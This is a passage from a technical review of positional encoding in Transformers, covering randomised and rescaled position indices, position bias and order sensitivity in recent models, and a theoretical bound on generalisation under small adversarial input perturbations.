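Test inputs received their indices in the same way. The average gap between neighbouring indices is about 50 in a 40-token input and about 4 in a 500-token input. Gaps of 4 or less also occur in training, where they make up about one in 13 gaps in a 40-token input, so the longer input contains little that is new to the model.

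Ruoss and colleagues compared randomised and ordinary versions of five encodings on 15 artificial tasks, using models without a causal mask. They averaged accuracy over all lengths from 41 to 500 and reported the best of 30 training runs. The best randomised encoding beat the best alternative, whether an ordinary encoding or none, by an average of 12.0 percentage points. The largest gain was 43.5 points, from 56.5% to 100%, on a task with a missing symbol in a repeated string. On binary multiplication and square roots, every version scored close to chance.

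Training with all the indices was not always enough. On string reversal, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, randomisation raised the accuracy of a learned absolute encoding only from 50.7% to 52.9%, while RoPE rose from 51.9% to 69.9%. Without sorted indices, the randomised sinusoidal encoding lost 15.7 points on average and did no better than guessing on nearly every task.

The method requires choosing a maximum length in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) removed this requirement in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* by drawing fractions instead of whole numbers. For each training input, they draw one number between 0 and 1 per token, sort the numbers and multiply them by 1,000. If the draw for "dog bites man" is 0.62, 0.08 and 0.31, the three words receive the indices 80, 310 and 620. A second draw of 0.97, 0.55 and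 0.05 would give them 50, 550 and 970.

At test time the indices are evenly spaced, so the output does not depend on chance. If the training inputs had three tokens, a three-token test input gets indices of about 167, 500 and 833, and a five-token input gets 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900. An input of any length fits into the same range. Inputs shorter than those in training keep the training spacing, because spreading them over the whole range would create unusually large gaps.

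In a copying task with a sinusoidal encoding, the new method kept accuracy at roughly 80% on inputs twice as long as any in training. A model without an encoding had already fallen to about 20% at one and a half times the training length. But the training and test indices must follow the same distribution. When Shimizu and colleagues drew the training indices from a bell curve but kept the test indices evenly spaced, a rotary model's accuracy on longer inputs fell from 83.7% to zero. Spacing the test indices to follow the bell curve brought it back up to 81.9%.

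The results for ordinary language are weaker. Shimizu and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters and tested them on seven sets of reading and commonsense questions. On questions longer than the training inputs, random fractions raised average accuracy from 34.47% to 35.78%. Most of this gain came from two tasks with two possible answers. On one of them, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 50.2%, which is still no better than guessing.

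Random fractions barely affected results at familiar lengths, averaging 35.94% compared with 35.84% for ordinary indices. With random whole numbers, Ruoss and colleagues found accuracy at the trained lengths largely unaffected, whereas Shimizu and colleagues found that it often stayed low. The amount of training probably explains the difference, since Ruoss and colleagues trained for two million steps and Shimizu and colleagues for 40,000. Random whole numbers therefore seem to slow learning more than they limit what a model can eventually learn.

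### Perturbed positions in image models

An image model usually divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *ComRoPE*'s experiments, a training image of 224 × 224 pixels has 14 patches along each side. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, so the first two patch centres lie at about 0.036 and 0.107. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has 32 patches along each side, and its first two centres lie at about 0.016 and 0.047. Larger images therefore contain coordinates that fall between those used in training.

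Position perturbation covers these gaps by replacing each patch's centre with a random point inside the patch during training. The point is drawn from a normal distribution truncated at the patch's edges. The perturbation intensity is the distribution's standard deviation, measured in patch widths. At an intensity of 1, every point in the patch is about equally likely. The patches never change places, because no point leaves its own patch.

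The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, at intensity 0 and then at intensity 1. ComRoPE-AP rotates each block of numbers according to one coordinate, while ComRoPE-LD rotates each block according to both.

| Encoding | 112 × 112 pixels | 224 × 224 (training size) | 512 × 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 19.7% → 30.0% | 58.6% → 58.8% | 42.7% → 51.0% |
| Standard RoPE | 36.4% → 36.9% | 62.0% → 63.1% | 50.6% → 51.1% |
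| ComRoPE-AP | 37.2% → 35.8% | 64.8% → 65.3% | 53.8% → 54.0% |
| ComRoPE-LD | 36.9% → 38.3% | 65.3% → 65.5% | 53.6% → 55.3% |

*ComRoPE* reports that perturbation improved accuracy at 512 × 512 pixels by a relative 19.5% for the absolute encoding and 2.9% for ComRoPE-LD. The absolute encoding gained 8.3 percentage points, from 42.66% to 50.99%. ComRoPE-LD gained about 1.7 points, which is a relative increase of 3.1% by the paper's table rather than the reported 2.9%. At the training size, the gains were only 0.14 and 0.22 points. With perturbation, ComRoPE-AP lost 1.4 points on the smallest images.

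The absolute encoding probably gained most because it depends on a table of position vectors. At a new image size, the model has to blend neighbouring vectors from the table, which it would otherwise never have done in training.

*AdPE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) chooses the perturbation adversarially instead of at random. Its models first learn from unlabelled images by reconstructing hidden patches, which they can often do by copying details from adjacent patches. AdPE makes copying harder by changing the positions of the hidden patches in the direction that most increases the reconstruction error. One version adds a small vector to the position embeddings, and another shifts the coordinates. Both use projected gradient descent, as PGD attacks do, and the extra computation is less than 1.5%.

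Wang and colleagues report that AdPE raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points over MAE, an existing method, from 83.6% to 84.4%. Much of this increase came from two other changes, training on several smaller crops of each image and using a relative encoding. Compared with a model that had both changes but no perturbation, AdPE gained only 0.19 points, from 84.17% to 84.36%. A badly chosen perturbation could also reduce accuracy, and one way of limiting the size of the coordinate shifts left it more than 1.7 points below MAE's.

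Although AdPE trains against an adversary, Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy on ordinary images. They also tried altering pixels with FGSM as a rival pretraining method, which lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 83.51% to at most 83.09%. No one has tested whether AdPE makes a model harder to attack through either pixels or positions.

### Rescaling the positions of a trained model

Repeating the training of a large language model with random indices would be expensive. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, instead compressed the indices of longer inputs into the range the model already knew. If L is the training length and L′ the new maximum, the token at position m receives the index

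m × L / L′

To extend a model's context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, for example, position interpolation divides every index by four. Token 6,000 receives the index 1,500, and the indices of neighbouring tokens differ by 0.25. Rotary encoding can use fractional indices directly because it only computes an angle from each index.

Chen and colleagues applied position interpolation to LLaMA 7B, which uses rotary position encodings. On a collection of books, the original model had a perplexity of 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. After interpolation and 1,000 steps of further training, perplexity was 6.95 at 8,192 tokens. Without interpolation, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on longer inputs extended the usable length only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

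The extended models lost little performance on ordinary inputs. At 2,048 tokens, the model extended to 8,192 had a perplexity of 7.13 on the books, slightly better than before extension, while a model extended to 32,768 had 7.23. On mathematical papers, perplexity at the original length rose by 0.01 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues also found minor losses on several standard benchmarks.

Interpolation probably causes some loss because it makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fastest rotary pair normally turns by 57.3 degrees from one token to the next, but by only 14.3 degrees after a fourfold extension.

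Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, reduced this problem by rescaling each pair differently. A pair that makes many full turns within the training length has already passed through every angle, so longer distances bring it no new ones. A pair that makes less than one turn would reach unfamiliar angles on longer inputs. For LLaMA models, YaRN leaves a pair unchanged if it makes more than 32 turns within the training length, and divides its speed by the extension factor s if it makes less than one. For a pair that makes r turns, with r between 1 and 32, the new speed is a weighted average:

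new speed = old speed × [(1 − γ)/s + γ], where γ = (r − 1)/31

The table applies both methods to three pairs when a model goes from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

| Turns within 2,048 tokens | Original turn per token | Position interpolation | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 326 (fastest pair) | 57.3° | 14.3° | 57.3° |
| 16.5 | 2.90° | 0.73° | 1.81° |
| 0.5 | 0.088° | 0.022° | 0.022° |

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (1 + 0.1 ln s)², which is about 1.30 for a fourfold extension. Like scaling by the logarithm of the input length, this helps offset attention dilution.

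Peng and colleagues extended the input length models can handle, using less than 0.1% of the original amount of training data. They warn that a fixed extension factor can reduce performance on short inputs. Their alternative, dynamic scaling, sets the factor from the current input length, so inputs within the original limit keep their original angles.

YaRN is much less effective without further training. When Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested it without further training on inputs up to twice the training length, in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, perplexity stayed low, but the model could not retrieve information placed far from the question. It performed much like a model that had received only the last part of the text.

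Gelberg and colleagues trace this to the slow pairs, which attention heads mainly use to match tokens by content. For the pair in the last row of the table and a key 1,500 tokens before the query, the angle is 132 degrees in the original model but 66 degrees after a twofold extension, so the pair contributes a different amount to the score for the same two words. At a distance of 10 tokens, the angle changes by less than half a degree. Any rescaling that keeps the slow pairs within the range of angles seen in training has this effect at long distances, although further training can teach the model to adjust.

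### Removing the encoding after training

Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, a method that removes rotary encoding from every layer near the end of training and then continues training briefly at the original length. It is meant to keep the faster learning of a rotary model while avoiding unfamiliar rotation angles, since the final model has no positional encoding.

Models of about 500 million parameters were trained for 16,000 steps, with the positional encoding removed at different times. The model that never had one reached a perplexity of 23.77. Removing the encoding halfway through gave 22.42, and removing it after 14,000 steps gave 21.73, almost the same as the 21.72 of a model that kept it throughout. The encoding was therefore useful mainly while the model was learning.

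Part of the reason is how a model without a positional encoding starts training. If all the tokens in an input are identical, so are their keys, and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and its predecessors. Changing the query or key matrices cannot alter this, so those matrices receive no training signal from such an input. Real tokens differ, but their embeddings start as small random vectors, so they are close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that attention then stays nearly even in every layer, and that the training signal for making it depend on position is weak. Rotary encoding, by contrast, makes attention uneven from the first step.

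Another test checked whether the models could find seven-digit numbers hidden in inputs twice the training length. Each input contained four numbers with descriptive labels. The comparison included NTK-aware scaling, which slows the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions more than the fast ones, and RNoPE-SWA, which uses rotary encoding in only some layers.

| Model | Number for one label | Numbers for several labels | All numbers under one label |
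|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 0.5% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 19.4% | 21.1% | 16.5% |
| RNoPE-SWA | 25.6% | 5.2% | 20.6% |
| No encoding throughout | 36.2% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| DroPE | 41.6% | 28.0% | 23.3% |

DroPE did best on all three tests but still failed in more than half of the trials. Leaving the encoding out of only some layers worked less well than leaving it out of all of them.

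Gelberg and colleagues then applied DroPE to SmolLM, an existing model with 360 million parameters. On inputs eight times the training length, the model found a single hidden number in 52.2% of trials with DroPE and 12.2% with YaRN. The advantage was much smaller on LongBench, a broad set of long-text tasks, where the average score was 13.81 with DroPE and 13.07 with YaRN.

DroPE had two advantages in these comparisons. The DroPE version of SmolLM was trained on at least 30 billion additional tokens, while the YaRN version had no additional training. Peng and colleagues designed YaRN mainly for use with fine-tuning. Gelberg and colleagues also adjusted the size of DroPE's attention scores using held-out text of the target length. The results show that a model can handle longer inputs without training on them, but they don't show that DroPE would beat a fine-tuned YaRN model.

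DroPE did not appear to reduce performance on ordinary inputs. SmolLM's average over six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 53.4%, possibly because of the extra training. However, such benchmarks can miss damage to retrieval. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) switched off the rotation of selected pairs in a trained 380-million-parameter model, without further training. In the most damaging case, average accuracy on six retrieval tasks fell from 27.72% to 21.57%, while commonsense accuracy barely changed, from 42.66% to 42.63%. DroPE's additional training may repair this kind of damage, but SmolLM's benchmark results don't establish that it does.

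## Shifting the position indices and reordering the input

Models trained without random position indices can rely on particular indices. Researchers have tested such models by giving the same tokens new indices and by reordering them. The software that runs a model normally assigns the indices, so changing them is mainly a laboratory test. But anyone who writes a prompt chooses the order of its documents, examples and answer options.

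### Adding a constant to every index

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, asked whether models with learned absolute vectors process a sentence the same way whatever position it starts at. Preceding text also affects how a model processes a sentence, so they raised the position indices without adding any text. In a phase shift of k = 100, the words of a sentence receive the indices 101, 102, 103 and so on. The words, their order and the distances between them stay the same.

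They tested four families of language model. RoBERTa fills in blanked-out words from the context on both sides, GPT-2 and OPT predict the next word under a causal mask, and BART joins an unmasked encoder to a causal decoder. One test paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Scores fell sharply under phase shifts for every family except RoBERTa, and the purely causal models did worst. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2 had its lowest perplexity at k = 0. A model that used only the distances between words would have had the same perplexity at every k.

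Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six language tasks. Accuracy usually fell when they shifted the position indices, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples. For many individual prompts, though, a shifted start gave the best accuracy. Larger models were affected more, which they take as a sign that absolute position vectors may need more data or training as models grow.

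They also fine-tuned models at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and tested each model at all four shifts. Performance dropped when the training and test shifts differed. It was also worse when both shifts were at least 100 than when both were 0, so overfitting to the indices used in fine-tuning explains only part of the drop.

Phase shifts also create inputs that are rare in pretraining. Developers usually pack several texts into one training input, so a sentence can start at index 101, but only after 100 other tokens. In a phase shift those tokens are missing, so a causal model receives a vector for position 101 while its mask indicates that almost nothing came before. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this mismatch hurts the causal models. Scores improved when they left the special opening token at its usual index and placed an end-of-sentence marker before the sentence, as in a packed input,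 and they used this setup for their main results. The drops in score still show that the models depend on absolute position, but some of the decline probably comes from the missing context.

### Multiplying every index

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, changed the spacing between indices. They took the trained position vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and put them into language models whose other weights started from random values. They then multiplied every index by 4, so neighbouring tokens were four positions apart. The table gives perplexity with normal and multiplied indices on a small and a large collection of Wikipedia text.

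| Position vectors from | 2 million tokens | 103 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (masked) | 147.93 → 198.61 | 12.45 → 323.12 |
| RoBERTa (masked) | 157.98 → 199.13 | 12.61 → 14.44 |
| GPT-2 (causal) | 172.97 → 171.20 | 25.83 → 25.74 |

Wang and Chen infer that masked models learn mainly which positions are close together, because neighbouring words are often enough to fill in a blank. Skipping indices removes that local information. GPT-2's position vectors encode absolute position more precisely. A linear formula could recover the position from them with an average error of 1.03 places, compared with 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT.

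BERT's training schedule may explain its extreme result. BERT trained first on inputs of 128 tokens and later on inputs of 512. Multiplying the indices of a 128-token input by four moves three quarters of them past 128, where the vectors had much less training.

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Wang and Chen do not say whether their models were also trained with the multiplied indices. If the models had trained only with consecutive indices, a slight improvement at a spacing of four would be surprising. The experiment may therefore show that GPT-2's vectors are just as useful when spread out, not that a trained model tolerates a sudden change in spacing.

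Both studies concern learned absolute vectors, which large language models have mostly replaced with rotary encoding. Adding a constant to every index has no effect on a rotary or relative model, but multiplying the indices changes the distances its scores depend on. The table shows this for "man" and "dog" in "dog bites man", with the same query, key and 30-degree rotation as in the earlier example.

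| Indices of "man" and "dog" | Distance | ALiBi penalty (slope 1/2) | Rotary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.866 |
| 103 and 101 | 2 | 1 | 1.866 |
| 12 and 4 | 8 | 4 | −1.866 |

Position interpolation also changes the distances between tokens, but by dividing them, which is one reason it works best with some further training. Even the phase shift, in the form Sinha and colleagues used, would affect a rotary model, because the first token keeps its index while the rest of the sentence moves away from it.

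### Shuffled image patches

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut photographs into a grid of squares, shuffled the squares and measured how well image models still classified the result. Their main models belong to the DeiT family, which divides an image into 196 patches and uses no causal mask. When the squares coincide with these patches, shuffling changes only the order of the tokens. Other grids can cut through patches and change their content as well.

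The DeiT models kept more of their accuracy on shuffled images than convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels. A DeiT model without a positional encoding still classified normal images reasonably well, and shuffling harmed it less than it harmed the version with one. It was more stable partly because a model with neither an encoding nor a mask ignores the order of whole patches.

Naseer and colleagues ran the test to find out whether positional encoding explains why these models can recognise partly hidden objects. They concluded that it does not, and that it adds little information about the structure of an image. This conclusion may be specific to ImageNet, where a few patches of fur or feathers can be enough to identify an animal. Stability under shuffling is an advantage only when the arrangement does not affect the correct answer. It does in the small Sudoku-like puzzles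 of Ito and colleagues, where a model without position information failed.

### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

In many prompts, the order of the documents, examples or answer options does not affect the correct answer. Language models still tend to use information better in some positions than in others, which researchers call position bias. A well-known form is "lost in the middle", where a model uses information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in between.

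The causal mask can produce a bias towards the beginning by itself. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* follows how much of each original token reaches the last token after several layers. Suppose that every token in "dog bites man" divides its attention equally between itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the vector for "man" is one third "dog", one third "bites" and one third "man". In the next layer it averages the three vectors again, but the vector for "bites" is by now half "dog", and the vector for "dog" is still entirely "dog". The share of "dog" becomes

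1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.61

while "bites" has 0.28 and "man" only 0.11. A third layer raises the share of "dog" to 0.79. The paper proves that, if the model's weights stay within certain limits, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the content.

The same mechanism makes order matter in deep causal models that have no positional encoding. He and Xing's regression model avoids this only because it has a single layer. With another masked layer, each example's vector would depend on the examples before it.

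But trained models do not concentrate all influence on the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by including the residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to its input. Suppose each new vector in the example is half attention output and half the token's own previous vector. After two layers, the shares are 0.32 for "dog", 0.24 for "bites" and 0.44 for "man". The middle word now has the least influence, as in the lost-in-the-middle pattern.

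If attention contributed a fixed share in every layer, the first token would still eventually dominate. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that it does so unless attention's contributions shrink fast enough with depth for their sum to stay finite. Real models have a limited number of layers, so the balance at that depth matters more than the limit of infinite depth.

They tested the theory on ten language models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, which use ALiBi or rotary encoding. For each position in the input, they measured how strongly a small change to the token's embedding affected the probability of the predicted next word. They then compared this profile of influence with the one the theory predicted. The error was the average distance that influence would have to move to make the two profiles match, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text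 collection, the error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with their share fixed at one half, and 0.09 with their share measured in each layer.

The ALiBi results are the strongest evidence that the architecture contributes to the bias, because Herasimchyk and colleagues set all content scores to zero and kept only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured residual shares. They could not do this for rotary models, because rotary encoding has nothing to rotate without content scores. They instead based their predictions for those models on attention patterns averaged over real text, which already include what the models learned. The study also measures influence rather than accuracy, so it supports only an indirect explanation of why models miss information in the middle.

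### What the encoding adds

An encoding that favours nearby tokens works against the mask. Under ALiBi, the weight of a token in a single layer falls exponentially with distance, but the number of indirect routes from a token to the end of the input grows with distance and with the number of layers. For slope s and about t layers, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* calculates that the two effects balance at a distance of

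t / (e^s − 1)

With a slope of 1/2, the greatest influence comes from about 18 tokens back at t = 12 and 37 tokens back at t = 24. A steeper slope moves this point closer to the end, and more layers move it towards the beginning. The paper derives a similar but much weaker effect for rotary encoding, assuming that the model uses only the slowest-turning pair and that no angle exceeds half a turn.

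The paper also trained small networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. The match was equally likely to be in any position in the training inputs, yet deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly with every encoding tested. ALiBi and rotary encoding both reduced this preference, ALiBi more than rotary.

In these small networks, a lost-in-the-middle pattern appeared only when the training data favoured both ends of the input. Herasimchyk and colleagues, by contrast, obtain such a pattern for ALiBi models without any content scores. The theory behind the small networks leaves out residual connections, which may explain part of the difference.

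Comparisons between finished models provide weaker evidence about the effect of the encoding. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found bias in both TULIP, which uses rotary encoding for text, and Long-CLIP, which uses absolute encoding. The bias was stronger in TULIP, but the two models also differ in their training, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference.

### Removing the effect of order

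A more direct way to separate the causes is to change the mask or the indices in a trained model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, do both in a method called PINE, which needs no further training. In every layer, PINE makes three changes:

1. It lets each document attend to all the others, including later ones. Within a document, the causal mask stays in place.
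2. It measures how relevant the other documents are to the current one, using queries and keys without their positional encoding.
3. It assigns new indices for that calculation, with the current document last and the most relevant documents closest to it.

None of these steps uses the original order of the documents, so the output does not depend on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove this and show that the proof needs both the new mask and the new indices.

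In one of their tests, models had to choose the better of two answers to a reasoning question. The table shows accuracy when the correct answer came first and when it came second. In the middle row, the later answer could not attend to the earlier one, but both answers kept their usual rotary indices.

| Method | Llama-3 8B: first | Llama-3 8B: second | Qwen1.5 7B: first | Qwen1.5 7B: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
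| Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| No attention between answers | 43.7% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 44.1% |
| PINE | 73.4% | 73.4% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The Llama results fit the theory. The model normally does better when the correct answer comes first, but blocking attention between the answers reverses this. This suggests that the mask favours the earlier answer and the rotary indices favour the later one. In Qwen, the same change strengthens the preference for the earlier answer. Rotary encoding therefore does not always favour recent text, as its formula also implies. The models may also prefer an answer labelled A or B for reasons unrelated to distance.

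Position bias can reverse within one family of models. On the full benchmark, the smallest Qwen1.5 model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 36.3% when the correct answer came first and 66.2% when it came second. The largest, with 110 billion, scored 87.2% and 75.7% respectively. Larger models usually have more layers, which should favour earlier text according to the theory. But they also learn more from their training, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of training.

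PINE probably improves accuracy less than reported. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report gains of mostly 8 to 10 percentage points on reasoning questions, compared with randomly ordered answers. But Llama-3 8B scored 65.3% with random order, lower than with either fixed order. Its random-order score should have been close to the average of those two scores, about 73%, which is almost the same as PINE's 73.4%. For Llama-3 70B, PINE scored 87.6% and the two fixed orders averaged about 84%, so the gain looks real but smaller than reported. PINE took about twice as long as normal processing with two answers and eight times as long with 20 documents.

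### Order sensitivity in models from 2026

Recent models still give different answers when their input is reordered. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models that process both text and images. It presented each question in six orders, rearranging the answer options, passages, documents or images, and measured how often at least one answer differed from the others. The average was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 62% for the smallest open-weight model, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

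Some of these changes would have happened without reordering, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues checked this by sending two Gemini models the inputs in the same order six times. On medical image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 3% of cases when the order stayed the same and in 10% when it varied. On medical questions with several text passages, the figures were 11% and 20%. Across the comparisons they report, reordering accounts for roughly 30% to 75% of the changes, so the raw rates overstate its effect.

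The effect of reordering also depends on what is moved. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models to rate film reviews on a five-point scale after giving them 25 labelled examples. Reordering the examples changed between 10% and 33% of the ratings, depending on the model. Placing some or all of the examples after the review instead of before it changed between 13.5% and 61.5%. The highest figure was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when all the examples came after the review.

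Wang, Zhou and colleagues also reversed the numbering of the scale, so that 5 meant "very negative". This changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings, but the reversal is not purely a test of position, since a model may already associate higher numbers with better reviews. When the models chose their outputs with some randomness, only six of the ten changed significantly more ratings when the scale was reversed than when the same prompt was repeated.

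Input order also affects models that judge other models' work. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of research ideas in both orders, and its verdict depended on the order in 250 of 1,200 comparisons. Another judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, had 220 such cases. Counting all of Gemini's order-dependent verdicts as ties did not change the ranking of the four competing models.

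A model can have little position bias on average and still be sensitive to order, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4 performed almost equally well wherever the relevant information appeared. Yet in the film-review test, reordering the examples changed about 30% of the ratings given by both versions of DeepSeek-V4, compared with 13% to 16% when an identical prompt ran twice with random sampling.

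Training also affects the bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a stronger bias in other languages than in English. A Qwen3 model with almost no bias in English had a noticeable one in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The mask and the encoding are the same for every language, so they alone cannot explain these differences. Less training text in those languages is a likely cause, although how a model splits each language into tokens may also contribute.

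### Training data and architecture compared

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) varied training and architecture separately. A decision model takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one pass. Software can use such a model to route a customer's request or choose an agent's next action.

All ten existing decision models tested were sensitive to the order of the options. Worst-case accuracy here counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. For OpenAI's Decisions API, worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. Some of the decline comes from a stricter test, because the number of orders tested equals the number of options. With 151 options, the model had to answer a question correctly in 151 orders instead of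 four.

For a controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data in which the correct option was equally likely to appear in any position. The table shows average accuracy over seven datasets and the difference between average and worst-case accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
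| Four passes over the data, same option order | 67.1% | 14.2 points |
| Four passes, new option order each time | 67.7% | 9.5 points |
| Correction for preferred positions | 67.9% | 12.5 points |
| Average of eight random orders at test time | 68.7% | 3.5 points |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 |

Balancing the position of the correct answer is not enough to remove the sensitivity to order, since the drop after standard training was still 10.4 points. Varying the order during training reduced the drop to 9.5 points, compared with 14.2 points for the same amount of training in a fixed order, but most of the sensitivity remained. Correcting for a general preference for certain positions did not help, which suggests that the effect of order differs from question to question.

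Tree attention removes both architectural sources of the problem. Each option can attend to the question and to its own earlier tokens but not to the other options, and every option starts from the same position index. The model therefore calculates identical vectors for an option wherever it appears in the list. A final token attends to the question and all the options, so the model can still compare them. In this experiment, training changed the size of the order effect, but only methods whose calculations did not depend on order removed it completely.

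Isolating the alternatives does not suit every task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on choosing between two answers to a reasoning question. It scored 56.5% with a similar method, which also blocks attention between documents and gives them the same indices, and 73.4% with PINE, which lets the answers attend to each other. The options in Liu and colleagues' datasets are mostly short labels or phrases that a model can process separately, whereas judging two long chains of reasoning may require comparing them step by step.

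## A bound on generalisation under adversarial attack

He and Xing extend their regression bound to prompts that an attacker has altered. They conclude that the attack increases the difference between models with and without a trainable encoding, and that the encoding makes a Transformer more vulnerable.

The bound concerns the robust generalisation gap, the average worst-case loss on new prompts minus that on the training prompts. Such gaps can be large. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, mention an image model with a robust accuracy of about 96% on its training data and 47% on test data. They bound the gap using adversarial Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the worst-case losses of a class of models can match random signs. He and Xing use the same measure.

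### The attack and the surrogate loss

The perturbation budget ε limits the total change to the inputs of all t examples and the query, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker cannot change the example outputs. With five-dimensional inputs and 30 examples, a prompt contains 155 input numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. At ε = 0.02, the attacker can change one of them by 0.02 or all of them by about 0.0016 each.

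The worst-case loss is hard to analyse because it contains a maximum over every permitted change. He and Xing replace it with a surrogate loss that is never smaller. They assume that a change of size ε moves the model's prediction f by at most L_x ε. The error |f − y| can then grow by no more than that amount, so

worst-case loss ≤ (|f − y| + L_x ε)²

For example, if the prediction misses by 0.5, L_x is 3 and ε is 0.02, the error under attack is at most 0.56. The squared loss rises from 0.25 to at most about 0.31.

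They also assume that predictions never exceed M in size and outputs never exceed M_y. The surrogate loss then changes at most L_h times as fast as the prediction, where

L_h = 2(M + M_y + L_x ε)

By a standard lemma, the complexity of the surrogate losses is at most L_h times the complexity of the predictions, so we only need to bound the complexity of the predictions, as in the clean case.

### Where the attack enters the bound

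In the clean bound, the model's effective weights lie in an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. Its width depends on the smallest singular value of the matrix of example inputs, which measures how much the examples reveal about the weights in the direction they cover least. For Gaussian inputs, this value is typically at least about √t − √d. An attack of size ε can lower it by at most ε. He and Xing therefore multiply the clean width, which is proportional to √(r/t), by

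Φ = 1 / (1 − √(d/t) − ε/√t)

The formula applies only when ε is less than √t − √d. Without an encoding, their bound on adversarial complexity is, up to a constant,

L_h × L_f √(rD log(t/r)) / √(mt) × Φ

where m is the number of training prompts and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the clean bound.

With a trainable encoding, the bound becomes

L_h × [L_f √(rD log(t/r)) / √(mt) × Φ + C_PE √d / √m + C_PE ε / √m]

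The middle term is what the encoding adds to the bound without an attack, where C_PE limits how far the encoding can move the effective weights. The last term is new and accounts for the attack. An attacked query differs from the original by a vector of length at most ε, and the same calculation that gives the middle term shows that these differences add C_PE ε / √m.

"Magnified under attack" refers to this last term. He and Xing compare an increase of C_PE √d / √m in the upper bound for clean prompts with an increase of C_PE (√d + ε) / √m for attacked prompts. Neither is a measured loss of accuracy.

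### The size of the effect

At ε = 0, Φ equals 1/(1 − √(d/t)), which is 1.69 for d = 5 and t = 30. It approaches 1 only if the attack weakens and the prompt also becomes very long. He and Xing mention only the first condition when they state that Φ approaches 1 and the clean bound returns. Their clean bound already contains the factor 1/(1 − √(d/t)) in its constant. When Φ is 1.70 at ε = 0.02, the attack therefore accounts only for the increase from 1.69 to 1.70, not for a 70% rise in the bound.

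The table shows how much each part of the bound grows relative to ε = 0, leaving out the factor L_h, which multiplies every part. The shared term appears with or without an encoding. The encoding adds the position term, which grows by ε/√d at every prompt length.

| ε | Φ at t = 30 | Growth of shared term, t = 30 | Growth of shared term, t = 10 | Growth of position term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
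| 0.02 | 1.70 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.72 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 6.6% | 28% | 8.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 10% | 48% | 13% |

He and Xing compared models with and without an encoding at ε = 0.02, where the position term grows by less than 1%. With 10 examples, the shared term grows faster than the position term, so the ratio between the two models' bounds falls under attack even though the absolute difference rises. For weak attacks, this happens whenever the number of examples, t, is below 4d, which is 20 here. The formulas therefore support the word "magnified" for the absolute difference, but not always for the relative one.

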